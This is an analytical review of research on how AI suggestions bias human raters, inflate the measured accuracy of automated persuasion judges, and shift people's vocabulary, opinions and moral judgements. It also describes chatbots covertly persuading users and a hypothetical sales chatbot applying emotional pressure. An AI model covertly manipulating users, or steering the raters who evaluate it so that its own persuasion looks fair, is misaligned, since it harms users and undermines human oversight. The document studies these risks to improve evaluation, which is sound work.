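An early experiment gives little reason to think that specialists are harder to sway than crowd workers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model averaged 44% without suggestions and 72% with them. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. The sample is tiny, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview.

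Suggestions can also narrow what raters look for. In an earlier stage of the same study, the four experts drew up the list of topics, and the two who saw GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its entries instead of adding their own. The final list, which all four agreed on, had 20 topics, five of which GPT-4 had missed, including policing and surveillance. A rater who works from a model's list of manipulative tactics could likewise overlook a tactic that isn't on it.

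*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reported a more reassuring result. Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked any crimes or accidents. Those who saw a model's suggestions agreed with one another more, yet stayed as close to the consensus as those who didn't. However, the assisted volunteers cast half of the votes that made up the consensus. If the suggestions had shifted their judgments in one direction, the consensus would have shifted too, so the comparison could easily have missed the effect.

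Raters who judge persuasion should sometimes answer that they can't tell, and suggestions may discourage that answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about obscure visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it would in a rating interface, and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, the share fell from 39% to 7%.

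In another of these experiments with money at stake, access to the AI's advice nearly doubled people's confidence and cut their correct answers from 33% to 17%. Payment made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, so the effect can be reduced. The questions were factual, though, and people may treat advice differently when they are unsure whether a message is manipulative.

### After the suggestions stop

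A company might show raters AI suggestions during training and then remove them for the ratings that count. This works only if the earlier suggestions don't influence the later ratings.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that the influence of AI suggestions can persist after the suggestions stop. They asked people to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI gave good advice except on one type of sample, which it always got wrong. In the second experiment, people with this help misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the AI was switched off, the people it had helped still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the unaided group. They also leaned towards the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells,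 for which they had never received advice.

The same two researchers later tested a remedy in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the third experiment, some participants first read a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased. The warning barely helped while the AI was on. After it was turned off, participants who had received no warning misclassified 24% of the problem samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI help. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant, although an earlier experiment in the paper had found a clearer benefit.

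Both papers measured the after-effect within a single short session. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found no such effect across two sessions held 28 days apart. They had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without. The order of the sessions made no detectable difference to how much the assistant helped. In the AI session, the students also recorded a first answer to each image before seeing the advice. These first answers were 60.4% accurate, the same as their answers in the session without AI.

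One possible reason for the different results is that the simulated AI in the tissue experiments made the same mistake every time, while the X-ray assistant made mistakes in both directions, leaving no simple rule to absorb. If so, the AI's influence is most likely to outlast the assistance when the AI leans consistently one way, such as by treating emotional appeals as fair. A rater who absorbed that leaning would carry it into later work done without AI, so the assistance would have changed the rater's own standards.

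### Automated judges look more accurate than they are

Developers who use a language model as a judge, as Akbulut and colleagues did, check its verdicts against human ones. If the humans saw the model's verdicts first, this comparison partly measures how readily people accept suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues measured the size of the error. They scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the raters also gave) with recall (the share of the raters' labels that the model also gave):

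F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided raters, but the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of raters who had seen its text suggestions. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when raters saw its suggestions instead. GPT-4's score on one label, trust in community organisations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Among the experts in Choi and colleagues' study, the model's precision rose from 44% to 71%.

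A simple formula shows where the extra points come from. Let a be the share of the model's labels that unaided raters would have given anyway, and u the share of the remaining labels that raters accept once they see them. If suggestions never put a rater off a label, then

measured agreement = a + (1 − a) · u.

If a is 40%, u is about 68% when measured agreement is 81%, and about 78% when it is 87%. By this estimate, raters accepted roughly two thirds to three quarters of the labels that an unaided majority would have left out. A developer could raise the measured score by making suggestions more prominent, without improving the model.

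Using a different model for the suggestions might not remove the inflation. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with unaided raters, so labels made with one model's help would probably inflate the other's scores too. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would recommend testing a model on labels it had influenced, but they expect it to happen anyway because reviewing a model's labels is a cheap way to make a dataset that looks human-labeled.

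The X-ray experiment is a useful parallel, although its labels were not made with AI. The AI assistant was trained on a public set of X-ray labels, and the students' answers were first scored against labels from the same source. By that measure, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainees regrade the images. The panel could not clearly classify 23 of the 50 images as healthy or arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that was not distinguishable from zero in the main analysis.

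Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 unclear images, where the assistant had steered students towards the answers in the public labels. The panel members often disagreed, so their grades may be no better than the public labels. Still, the assistant looked most helpful on the images whose public labels were most open to dispute.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by hiring more of them. The classic justification is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority increasingly certain to be wrong.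 The calculation is the same as for the earlier panels of 11 and 101 people, except that p is now the chance that a voter is right.

Voters are independent if, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing that one voter got it right doesn't help you predict whether another did. Voters who all see the same suggestion aren't independent in this sense, because when the suggestion is wrong, many of them are likely to be wrong together.

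Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still do better than a single voter when votes are correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough. In 2004, Franz Dietrich and Christian List showed that when jurors all rely on the same body of evidence, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to reach the verdict that the evidence supports, which is not always the true one. The chance of a correct verdict therefore cannot exceed the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

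An AI suggestion can act as that common evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's suggestions are right 80% of the time. Each rater who sees a suggestion has a 70% chance of voting for it, whether or not it is right, and the raters don't otherwise influence one another. A single assisted rater is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Unaided raters in this example are right 60% of the time, independently of one another.

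| Number of raters | Majority right without suggestions | Majority right with suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

The suggestions make each rater slightly more accurate but make a large panel much less accurate. With 101 raters, the majority almost always follows the suggestion, so the panel is right only as often as the model is. Testing raters one at a time would make the suggestions look helpful, and a developer who then relied on a large panel would lose most of the accuracy the extra raters could have added.

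### The effective number of raters

Many ratings are scores instead of votes, such as how manipulative a message is on a scale from one to five. For scores, a standard formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation costs. If each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of n ratings is

variance of the average = (σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

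With independent raters, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. To find how many independent raters would give an equally precise average, set σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 raters with r = 0.3, the effective number is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, so the panel is about as precise as three independent raters. Hiring 10,000 would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is also about 3.3. Even at r = 0.1, a panel of any size can be no more precise than ten independent raters.

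The 0.3 is only an illustration, since none of these experiments estimated r, the correlation between raters' errors, for judgements of manipulation. Estimating it would be hard because identifying errors requires an answer key. Agreement between raters can't be used instead, because raters agree when they are all correct as well as when they share an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that, for the same reason, studies that judge AI-assisted labels by how well raters agree may overestimate the labels' quality.

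### A bias that everyone shares

The effective number of raters describes a loss of precision. A panel can also be precise and wrong, if something pushes every rater in the same direction. To separate the two problems, write each rating as the true value, plus a bias b that is the same for everyone, plus an individual error. The average squared error of the panel's result is then

b² + (σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r).

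The number of raters appears only in the second term.

Suppose unaided raters would give a message an average manipulativeness score of 3.5, which we treat as the true value. An AI suggestion lowers everyone's score by half a point. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of one, and their errors are independent apart from this shared shift. With 100 raters, the panel's average is about 3.0, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. With 10,000 raters, the margin shrinks to about 0.02, but the average is still about 3.0. Adding raters makes the developer more confident in the average without correcting the half-point error.

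With no bias and r at 0.3 instead, the average of 100 ratings is right in expectation, but its true margin of error is about 1.1 points. A developer who assumes independence would report 0.2 points and trust the result far too much.

Testing more messages can help with correlated errors. If the model's suggestions are too harsh on some messages and too lenient on others, the errors that raters share on each message tend to cancel across a large collection. But a model that rates its own style of persuasion as fair could make raters more lenient on every message, and adding raters or messages wouldn't correct that. The bias also wouldn't show in the ratings, because a panel whose members are all half a point too lenient can have a normal spread of scores.

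Both problems are forms of shared error, but they need different remedies. Showing raters suggestions from different models, or showing some raters none, would lower r. Detecting b requires a comparison with raters who did not see the suggestion, such as Schroeder and colleagues' control group.

### When suggestions make raters more accurate

On many tasks, AI suggestions are often right. If the model in the table were right 99% of the time instead of 80%, a panel of 101 assisted raters would be right about 99% of the time and would slightly beat the unaided panel. Current models also make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 on many tasks. A hospital that has tested an assistant against biopsy results and found it very accurate has good reason to want its doctors to follow its suggestions.

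People often don't check an answer even when they can. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 raters review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in these suggestions, and the table with the correct figure was on the same screen. Raters caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for which figures count. A cash bonus for the most accurate raters made no meaningful difference, and people who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Every participant saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without them.

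Judging whether an influence was acceptable is closer to applying those rules than to spotting a misspelled number, and there is no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm the answer. To know whether a model's suggestions about manipulation are right 80% or 99% of the time, someone has to compare them with judgements that the model did not influence. The hospital can check that its assistant is reliable before doctors rely on it, but the developer of a persuasion judge needs unaided raters for that check, and there are none left once every rater works with suggestions.

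In an endorsement test, the developer also wants to measure raters' own reactions, because the test is about what people approve of. An AI suggestion can help a rater see the facts correctly by pointing out a misread number, but a suggestion that a message is "fair" may just replace the rater's reaction with the model's judgment.

Some suggestions could still help without doing this. For example, a model could point out that a message falsely says an offer ends at midnight, when the rater would otherwise have missed it. The rater can check the claim and may then condemn the message by their own standards. Developers could therefore limit suggestions to checkable facts and leave the verdict to the rater, although a model can still bias the verdict by choosing which facts to mention.

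Another partial solution is to record each persuasion rating both before and after the rater sees the AI's suggestion, as the X-ray experiment did with students' answers. A developer could then test an automated judge on the first ratings and compare the two sets to measure how much the suggestions changed raters' answers. The tissue experiments are a reason to be careful with even the first ratings, because by the fiftieth message a rater has already seen 49 suggestions and may have started to judge as the model does.

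## Has AI changed how whole populations speak and think?

Standards shaped by AI are a serious problem only if AI's influence on people lasts when they aren't using it, and if it affects enough people to change the whole pool of raters. The best population-wide evidence concerns vocabulary. The evidence on opinions and moral judgements comes mainly from experiments, many of which lasted a single session.

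Writing is weak evidence of whether AI has changed how people speak and think, because people can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them. Unscripted speech is better evidence, since speakers have to choose their words as they talk.

### ChatGPT's favourite words on podcasts

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. The current version covers 737,083 hours of English-language audio from 824,634 episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. To keep out scripted shows, they required at least two speakers who took turns, and trained a program on human ratings to recognise spontaneous talk.

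The researchers identified words characteristic of ChatGPT by asking several OpenAI models to polish or rephrase texts people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The more often the models introduced a word, the higher its "GPT score". "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

If podcasters said "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that alone would prove little, because words come in and out of fashion anyway. The researchers needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds a stand-in for "delve" out of other words, the donors, that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. If y<sub>j,t</sub> is the share of episodes in month t that contain donor word j, the stand-in is a weighted average:

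ŷ<sub>t</sub> = Σ w<sub>j</sub> · y<sub>j,t</sub>, where no weight w<sub>j</sub> is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The researchers chose the weights that made the stand-in track the use of "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release, then kept those weights fixed. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap between the stand-in and the actual use of "delve" after the release.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "delve" appears in 1.0% of episodes before the release, and that the average of two other words, one at 0.8% and one at 1.2%, matches it well. After the release, those two words rise to 0.9% and 1.3%, so their average predicts 1.1% for "delve". If "delve" actually appears in 1.58% of episodes, its use is 44% above the prediction.

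The donor words can't be close synonyms of the word being studied. A speaker who switches from "explore" to "delve" says "explore" less, so a stand-in for "delve" built from "explore" would fall because of ChatGPT and make the gap between the two look too big.

The real gap 13 to 18 months after the release was also 44% in science and technology podcasts (95% confidence interval 22–63%). It was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result was just short of statistical significance. There was a weak rise of 9% in a general sample of podcasts and a slight fall in sports podcasts.

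Two checks make chance or a long-running trend unlikely explanations. First, Yakura and colleagues extended the analysis to 3,535 words. Of the 36 with the highest GPT scores, 28 rose relative to their stand-ins (13 clearly) and eight fell (two clearly). Second, they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and on average, use of the same words did not accelerate at any of them.

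For an observational study, this is strong evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people talk. The speakers may have picked up the words from AI-written articles or from each other, rather than from using ChatGPT themselves.

### The fall of "delve"

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% below its stand-in in science and technology podcasts, 30% below in business podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. Other words associated with AI, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their stand-ins.

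By then "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models no longer overused it. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word because they didn't want to sound like a chatbot. If so, people can drop an AI habit once they recognise it. But AI still influences the speech of people who avoid a word because of it, and the less notorious words stayed in use.

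The size of the later fall is less certain than the size of the rise, because the researchers fitted the stand-in to usage before November 2022. By 2026, use of the donor words could have drifted for unrelated reasons for more than three years. For the general sample, the confidence interval runs from 7% to 57% below the stand-in.

### An experiment with mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. For each of several objects, the researchers randomly picked one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", for the chatbot to use consistently. Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot.

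They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the alternative in 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the researchers randomised the words, the chatbot must have caused the difference. However, three minutes is a short time, and people pick up words from each other in much the same way. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between humans. Chatbots differ from human speakers because hundreds of millions of people use the same handful of models at once, so many people can pick up the same words from the same source.

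### A more cautious study of speech

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a more mixed pattern in a smaller collection. They gathered 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, and compared episodes from before and after 2022. Of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 occurred in the transcripts. Fourteen of these became more common, five of them significantly, and six became less common, "crucial" and "realm" significantly. On average, use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms barely changed.

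Anderson and colleagues leave open whether this was natural language change or an effect of AI. Comparing two periods can't distinguish these explanations, because a word that was already becoming fashionable would also be more common in the second period. Changes in topic can also make a word more common. For example, "align" rose significantly, but technology podcasts had begun to talk a good deal about aligning AI.

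Yakura and colleagues' design deals with this better, since each stand-in already reflects the word's earlier trend. But a model trained on human writing may favour words that were already becoming more common, and both studies are compatible with ChatGPT having sped up some changes that would have happened anyway.

The changes are also small in absolute terms. In Anderson and colleagues' transcripts, "delve" rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which is roughly one extra "delve" for every 730,000 words of conversation. With so few uses, the difference was not statistically significant.

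None of this shows a change in moral standards. A podcaster who starts saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" still admires the same behaviour, and saying "delve" doesn't commit anyone to a view about flattery or emotional pressure.

The podcast evidence shows that chatbots can influence how people behave when they aren't using them, mostly without people noticing. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential ways of thinking could spread the same way. Perhaps they could, but words spread more easily because nobody has a reason to resist a word like "mug", whereas people often have reasons for their moral views and friends who would object if they changed them.

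### Writing that varies less

Writing style may seem closer to thought than single words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined over 880,000 texts and found that writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT came out.

Researchers scored the complexity of each text's language and tracked the variance of those scores, which measures how much texts differ from one another. After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. In the abstracts, it had been declining since at least 2018 and the decline sped up after the release, which fits the idea that AI can accelerate an existing trend. In the news articles, it dropped sharply at the time of the release, but the monthly amount of AI-written text did not predict the changes in variance.

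These are correlations. AI also wrote or edited some of the texts, so the writing could have become more uniform even if nobody's own style had changed.

A separate experiment shows how AI could have this effect. Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish or rephrase 2,000 texts written before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed almost the same, but in most cases the variance in complexity fell, with significant reductions of 21–50%. The models clearly caused this, but the experiment didn't measure how people write by themselves. Texts edited by AI could become more alike even if people still thought as differently as ever.

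This is a problem for anyone trying to infer a society's norms from what people write. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict a writer's traits from a text. When run on AI-edited versions of the texts, the programs tended to overestimate the writers' age, how likely they were to be Democrats and how concerned they were with morality. A researcher who tracked public morals through recent writing could report a rise in moral concern that came entirely from the editing.

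### Reading and writing with AI

The evidence on opinions comes from experiments that compare people who read AI text with others. Shu, Karell and colleagues' *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026) used a set-up close to ordinary use. Participants read about two events in American history, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia summaries, another read summaries that GPT-4o had written without political instructions, and two more read versions it had written from a liberal or a conservative point of view. All the summaries were factually accurate.

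Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers. If you picked one reader at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be more liberal about 54% of the time.

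So the choice of source caused a small difference in opinion, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The study's 1,912 participants were spread over four groups, the difference wasn't significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and the researchers measured opinions right after the reading. Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard either, so we can't tell from this result which of the two sources was slanted.

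A tenth of a point hardly matters for one reader, but it matters more for a panel of raters who all learned their history from the same model, because they would all lean the same way.

Writing with AI seems to move people further, at least when someone has deliberately biased the AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

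Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while a program suggested sentence completions that argued for it. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards that position. A third group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

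The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and measured people's opinions weeks beforehand and again afterwards. People who wrote with the biased program moved towards its position, while people who wrote alone did not.

The researchers are not sure why this happens. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI switch from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating the ones on the screen. That might explain why rejecting the suggestions protected writers so little, since they still have to think about a suggestion to reject it.

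This assistant would have passed an endorsement test. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who had its help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced them. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to how far their views moved.

Warnings may work better when people can see that the AI is arguing with them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking with a model that tried to change their minds.

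### Conversations that aim to persuade

The largest experiments use open persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

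Similar experiments before elections moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). In the United States, Donald Trump's supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models were more persuasive than every human group. The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, a much longer gap than in earlier studies.

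| Study | What the AI did | Effect right afterwards | Effect later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shu and colleagues | Summarised history, with no political instructions | 0.1 on a 5-point scale | Not measured |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Suggested biased sentence endings | Almost 0.5 on a 5-point scale | Not measured |
| US election experiment, reported by Vanguard | Argued for Harris | Almost 4 points out of 100 | About a third left after one month |
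| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 (GPT-4o) | Argued about British politics | About 10 points out of 100 | 36–42% left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Argued about British politics | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points left after 5–10 months |

Most of the effect fades, and much of the fading seems to happen early. After ten months, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points remained, or about 15%. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would have remained. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, and the 1.9 points could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3. Even less remained of the human persuaders' effect, which fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

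Some effects don't last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot that challenged people's assumptions about political parties changed their attitudes, but the change had disappeared by the follow-up. Charitable giving showed the same pattern in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. When participants made a new decision about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

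So one conversation is unlikely to have much effect on a rater's views a year later. But a user may talk to a chatbot every day, and these experiments can't show whether the small lasting effects would add up.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives tentative evidence that an AI's influence grows with repeated exposure. In one version of the experiment, 50 people repeatedly judged whether faces looked more sad or more happy, alongside a biased AI that they thought was another person. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. But this was a single session on a perceptual task, so the result may not apply to years of political or moral conversation.

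People in these experiments were also poor judges of how they had been persuaded. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model argued either for or against the theory, and could move belief substantially in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and said they trusted AI more, than those who heard the case against it.

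Likewise, participants in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were hardly any more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false. If a company had asked either group whether they approved of how they were being influenced, their approval would have been very little evidence that the influence was honest.

Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy belief, and that models did much less to spread conspiracies when told to use only accurate information. Influence that fades or can be corrected threatens future judgement less than influence that people keep and defend.

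### Moral judgements

The experiment most relevant to the worry about moral standards is also one of the smallest. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings. For four other acts, they talked with a second chatbot that kept to neutral topics.

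When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 after two weeks. When it argued for leniency, they fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 after two weeks. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations did not change significantly. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the persuasive one was trying to change their views.

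If the result holds up, a short conversation can change a moral judgement for at least two weeks without the person realising. The design calls for caution because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this drift, because ratings of those acts were not extreme to begin with, averaging about 5.5. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but a larger replication would be more convincing.

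The changes were also narrow. Participants did not consistently change their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers. Each participant re-rated an act they had just discussed, so the study can't show whether they would have judged a new case differently. A person can come to think one instance of nepotism is less serious while keeping the same standard for nepotism in general. A change in a rater's standards would have to carry over to messages they had never discussed with an AI.

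Changes like these may sometimes be improvements. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44% of participants said that talking to a language model had changed their views on American politics, and nearly the same share said so about AI policy. The changes tended to resemble those in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens discuss an issue at length. Many people regard such polls as a good way to form an opinion, so AI influence in the same direction doesn't obviously corrupt people's views.

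*DeliberationBench* also found no significant overall difference between the models in how they affected people's beliefs. If different models move people in the same direction, a company that seeks independent raters among a competitor's users could still get people with the same lean as its own users.

### From the laboratory to the public

These experiments show that AI can change what people think, and the podcast study shows that ChatGPT has changed how some people talk. Neither shows that AI has changed the opinions of whole populations, and evidence of that is harder to get than evidence about word use.

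Researchers could repeat the podcast study with survey questions in place of words. They could measure how strongly the leading models favor one side on each of hundreds of questions that pollsters have asked for decades. They could then check whether public opinion moved furthest toward the models' side on the questions where the models favor it most strongly. Questions on which the models favor neither side would serve as donors for the comparison.

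It would be difficult to show that AI had changed public opinion. Pollsters repeat many questions only every year or two, so it would be hard to date a change as precisely as the podcast study did with monthly data. Wars, elections and prices also change people's opinions, whereas they rarely affect how often people say "meticulous". The models learned their opinions from people, so they may reflect a shift that was already under way. And some answers to online surveys now come from chatbots, so a poll could drift towards the models' opinions even if nobody had changed their mind.

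## Could AI shift what counts as acceptable persuasion?

If AI changed the norms of persuasion, it would damage endorsement tests more than if it changed people's opinions about strikes or the death penalty, because raters use the norms of persuasion to judge an AI's conduct. Some of these norms are only expectations people have of one another, while others are written into laws, court rulings and the definitions AI companies use in their tests. The written norms are harder to change, but several depend on what ordinary people know or notice, or on what traders regard as honest.

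Suppose a travel website's chatbot sells insurance. When a customer declines, the chatbot replies that it would hate to think of her alone in a foreign hospital with no way to pay. Many people today would find that a little too pushy. Now suppose that in five years every shopping chatbot talks like this.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are beliefs about how common a behaviour is, from injunctive norms, which are beliefs about how much other people approve of it. The two can differ. For example, most drivers know that speeding is common, but also that their neighbours don't want it outside the local school.

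Seeing a practice many times changes the descriptive belief directly. A customer who encounters the worried chatbot on every site will correctly conclude that it is common. The injunctive belief can then change too, because she hears few complaints and infers that other people don't mind.

A customer may be wrong about what other customers find acceptable. Suppose 70 of 100 customers dislike the practice but keep quiet because nobody else seems bothered. In an endorsement test, 30% would say yes to "Do you find this acceptable?", but a clear majority might say yes to "Would most people find this acceptable?" The mistaken belief can later come true as people relax their own standards to match what they think everyone else accepts.

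Familiarity doesn't always bring approval, though. Unwanted sales calls have been common for decades, and people still hate them. Podcasters apparently began to avoid "delve" once it became notorious as a chatbot word, and customers could turn against feigned concern in the same way.

In *Recommended to you*, Geber and Stahel (2026) tested whether algorithms can change perceived norms. They showed 1,021 Swiss social media users a post about digital immortality, the use of chatbots or avatars to imitate someone who has died. A control group saw no label on the post. The other participants saw a label saying that it had been recommended by an online friend, by an algorithm, or by an algorithm because it was the most read. Participants then rated how common they thought it was for people to discuss digital immortality or consider it for themselves, and how much others approved.

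The labels made no detectable difference. This is evidence against the idea that a single cue from an algorithm can change what people consider normal, but it is little evidence about the effect of years of exposure. Many participants had also barely noticed the label. On a seven-point scale, the friend group rated the statement that social contacts had recommended the post at only 3.0 on average, against 2.1 in the control group. The experiment also concerned norms about engaging with a topic, which may not change in the same way as norms about persuasion.

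Two correlations in the data are more suggestive. People who spent more time on social media thought that discussing digital immortality was more common and more approved of. This would be expected if exposure shapes perceived norms, although heavy users may differ in other ways. Participants' intention to discuss the topic was also more closely correlated with the norms they saw among people close to them than with those among social media users in general. If norms of persuasion work like this, chatbots' behaviour may matter less than what friends and relatives pick up from it, for instance when they send each other messages that a chatbot drafted.

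### Honest market practice and the average consumer

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) governs how businesses may influence consumers. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as directly urging children to buy something, and only a revision of the directive can change the list. Such advertising would stay illegal even if it became popular.

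Article 5 of the European Union directive sets a general test for practices that aren't on the list. A practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. To apply either condition, a judge has to consider facts outside the directive's text.

Professional diligence is the care one can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with "honest market practice" or good faith. Once every travel site has a chatbot that sounds worried, a seller can argue that this is now market practice. A judge can answer that a common practice isn't necessarily an honest one, but judges form their idea of honesty in the same society as everyone else. The directive also does not affect "accepted advertising and marketing practices" if they don't impair a consumer's ability to make an informed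 decision. Product placement is one of its examples, and new techniques could also qualify as people come to accept them.

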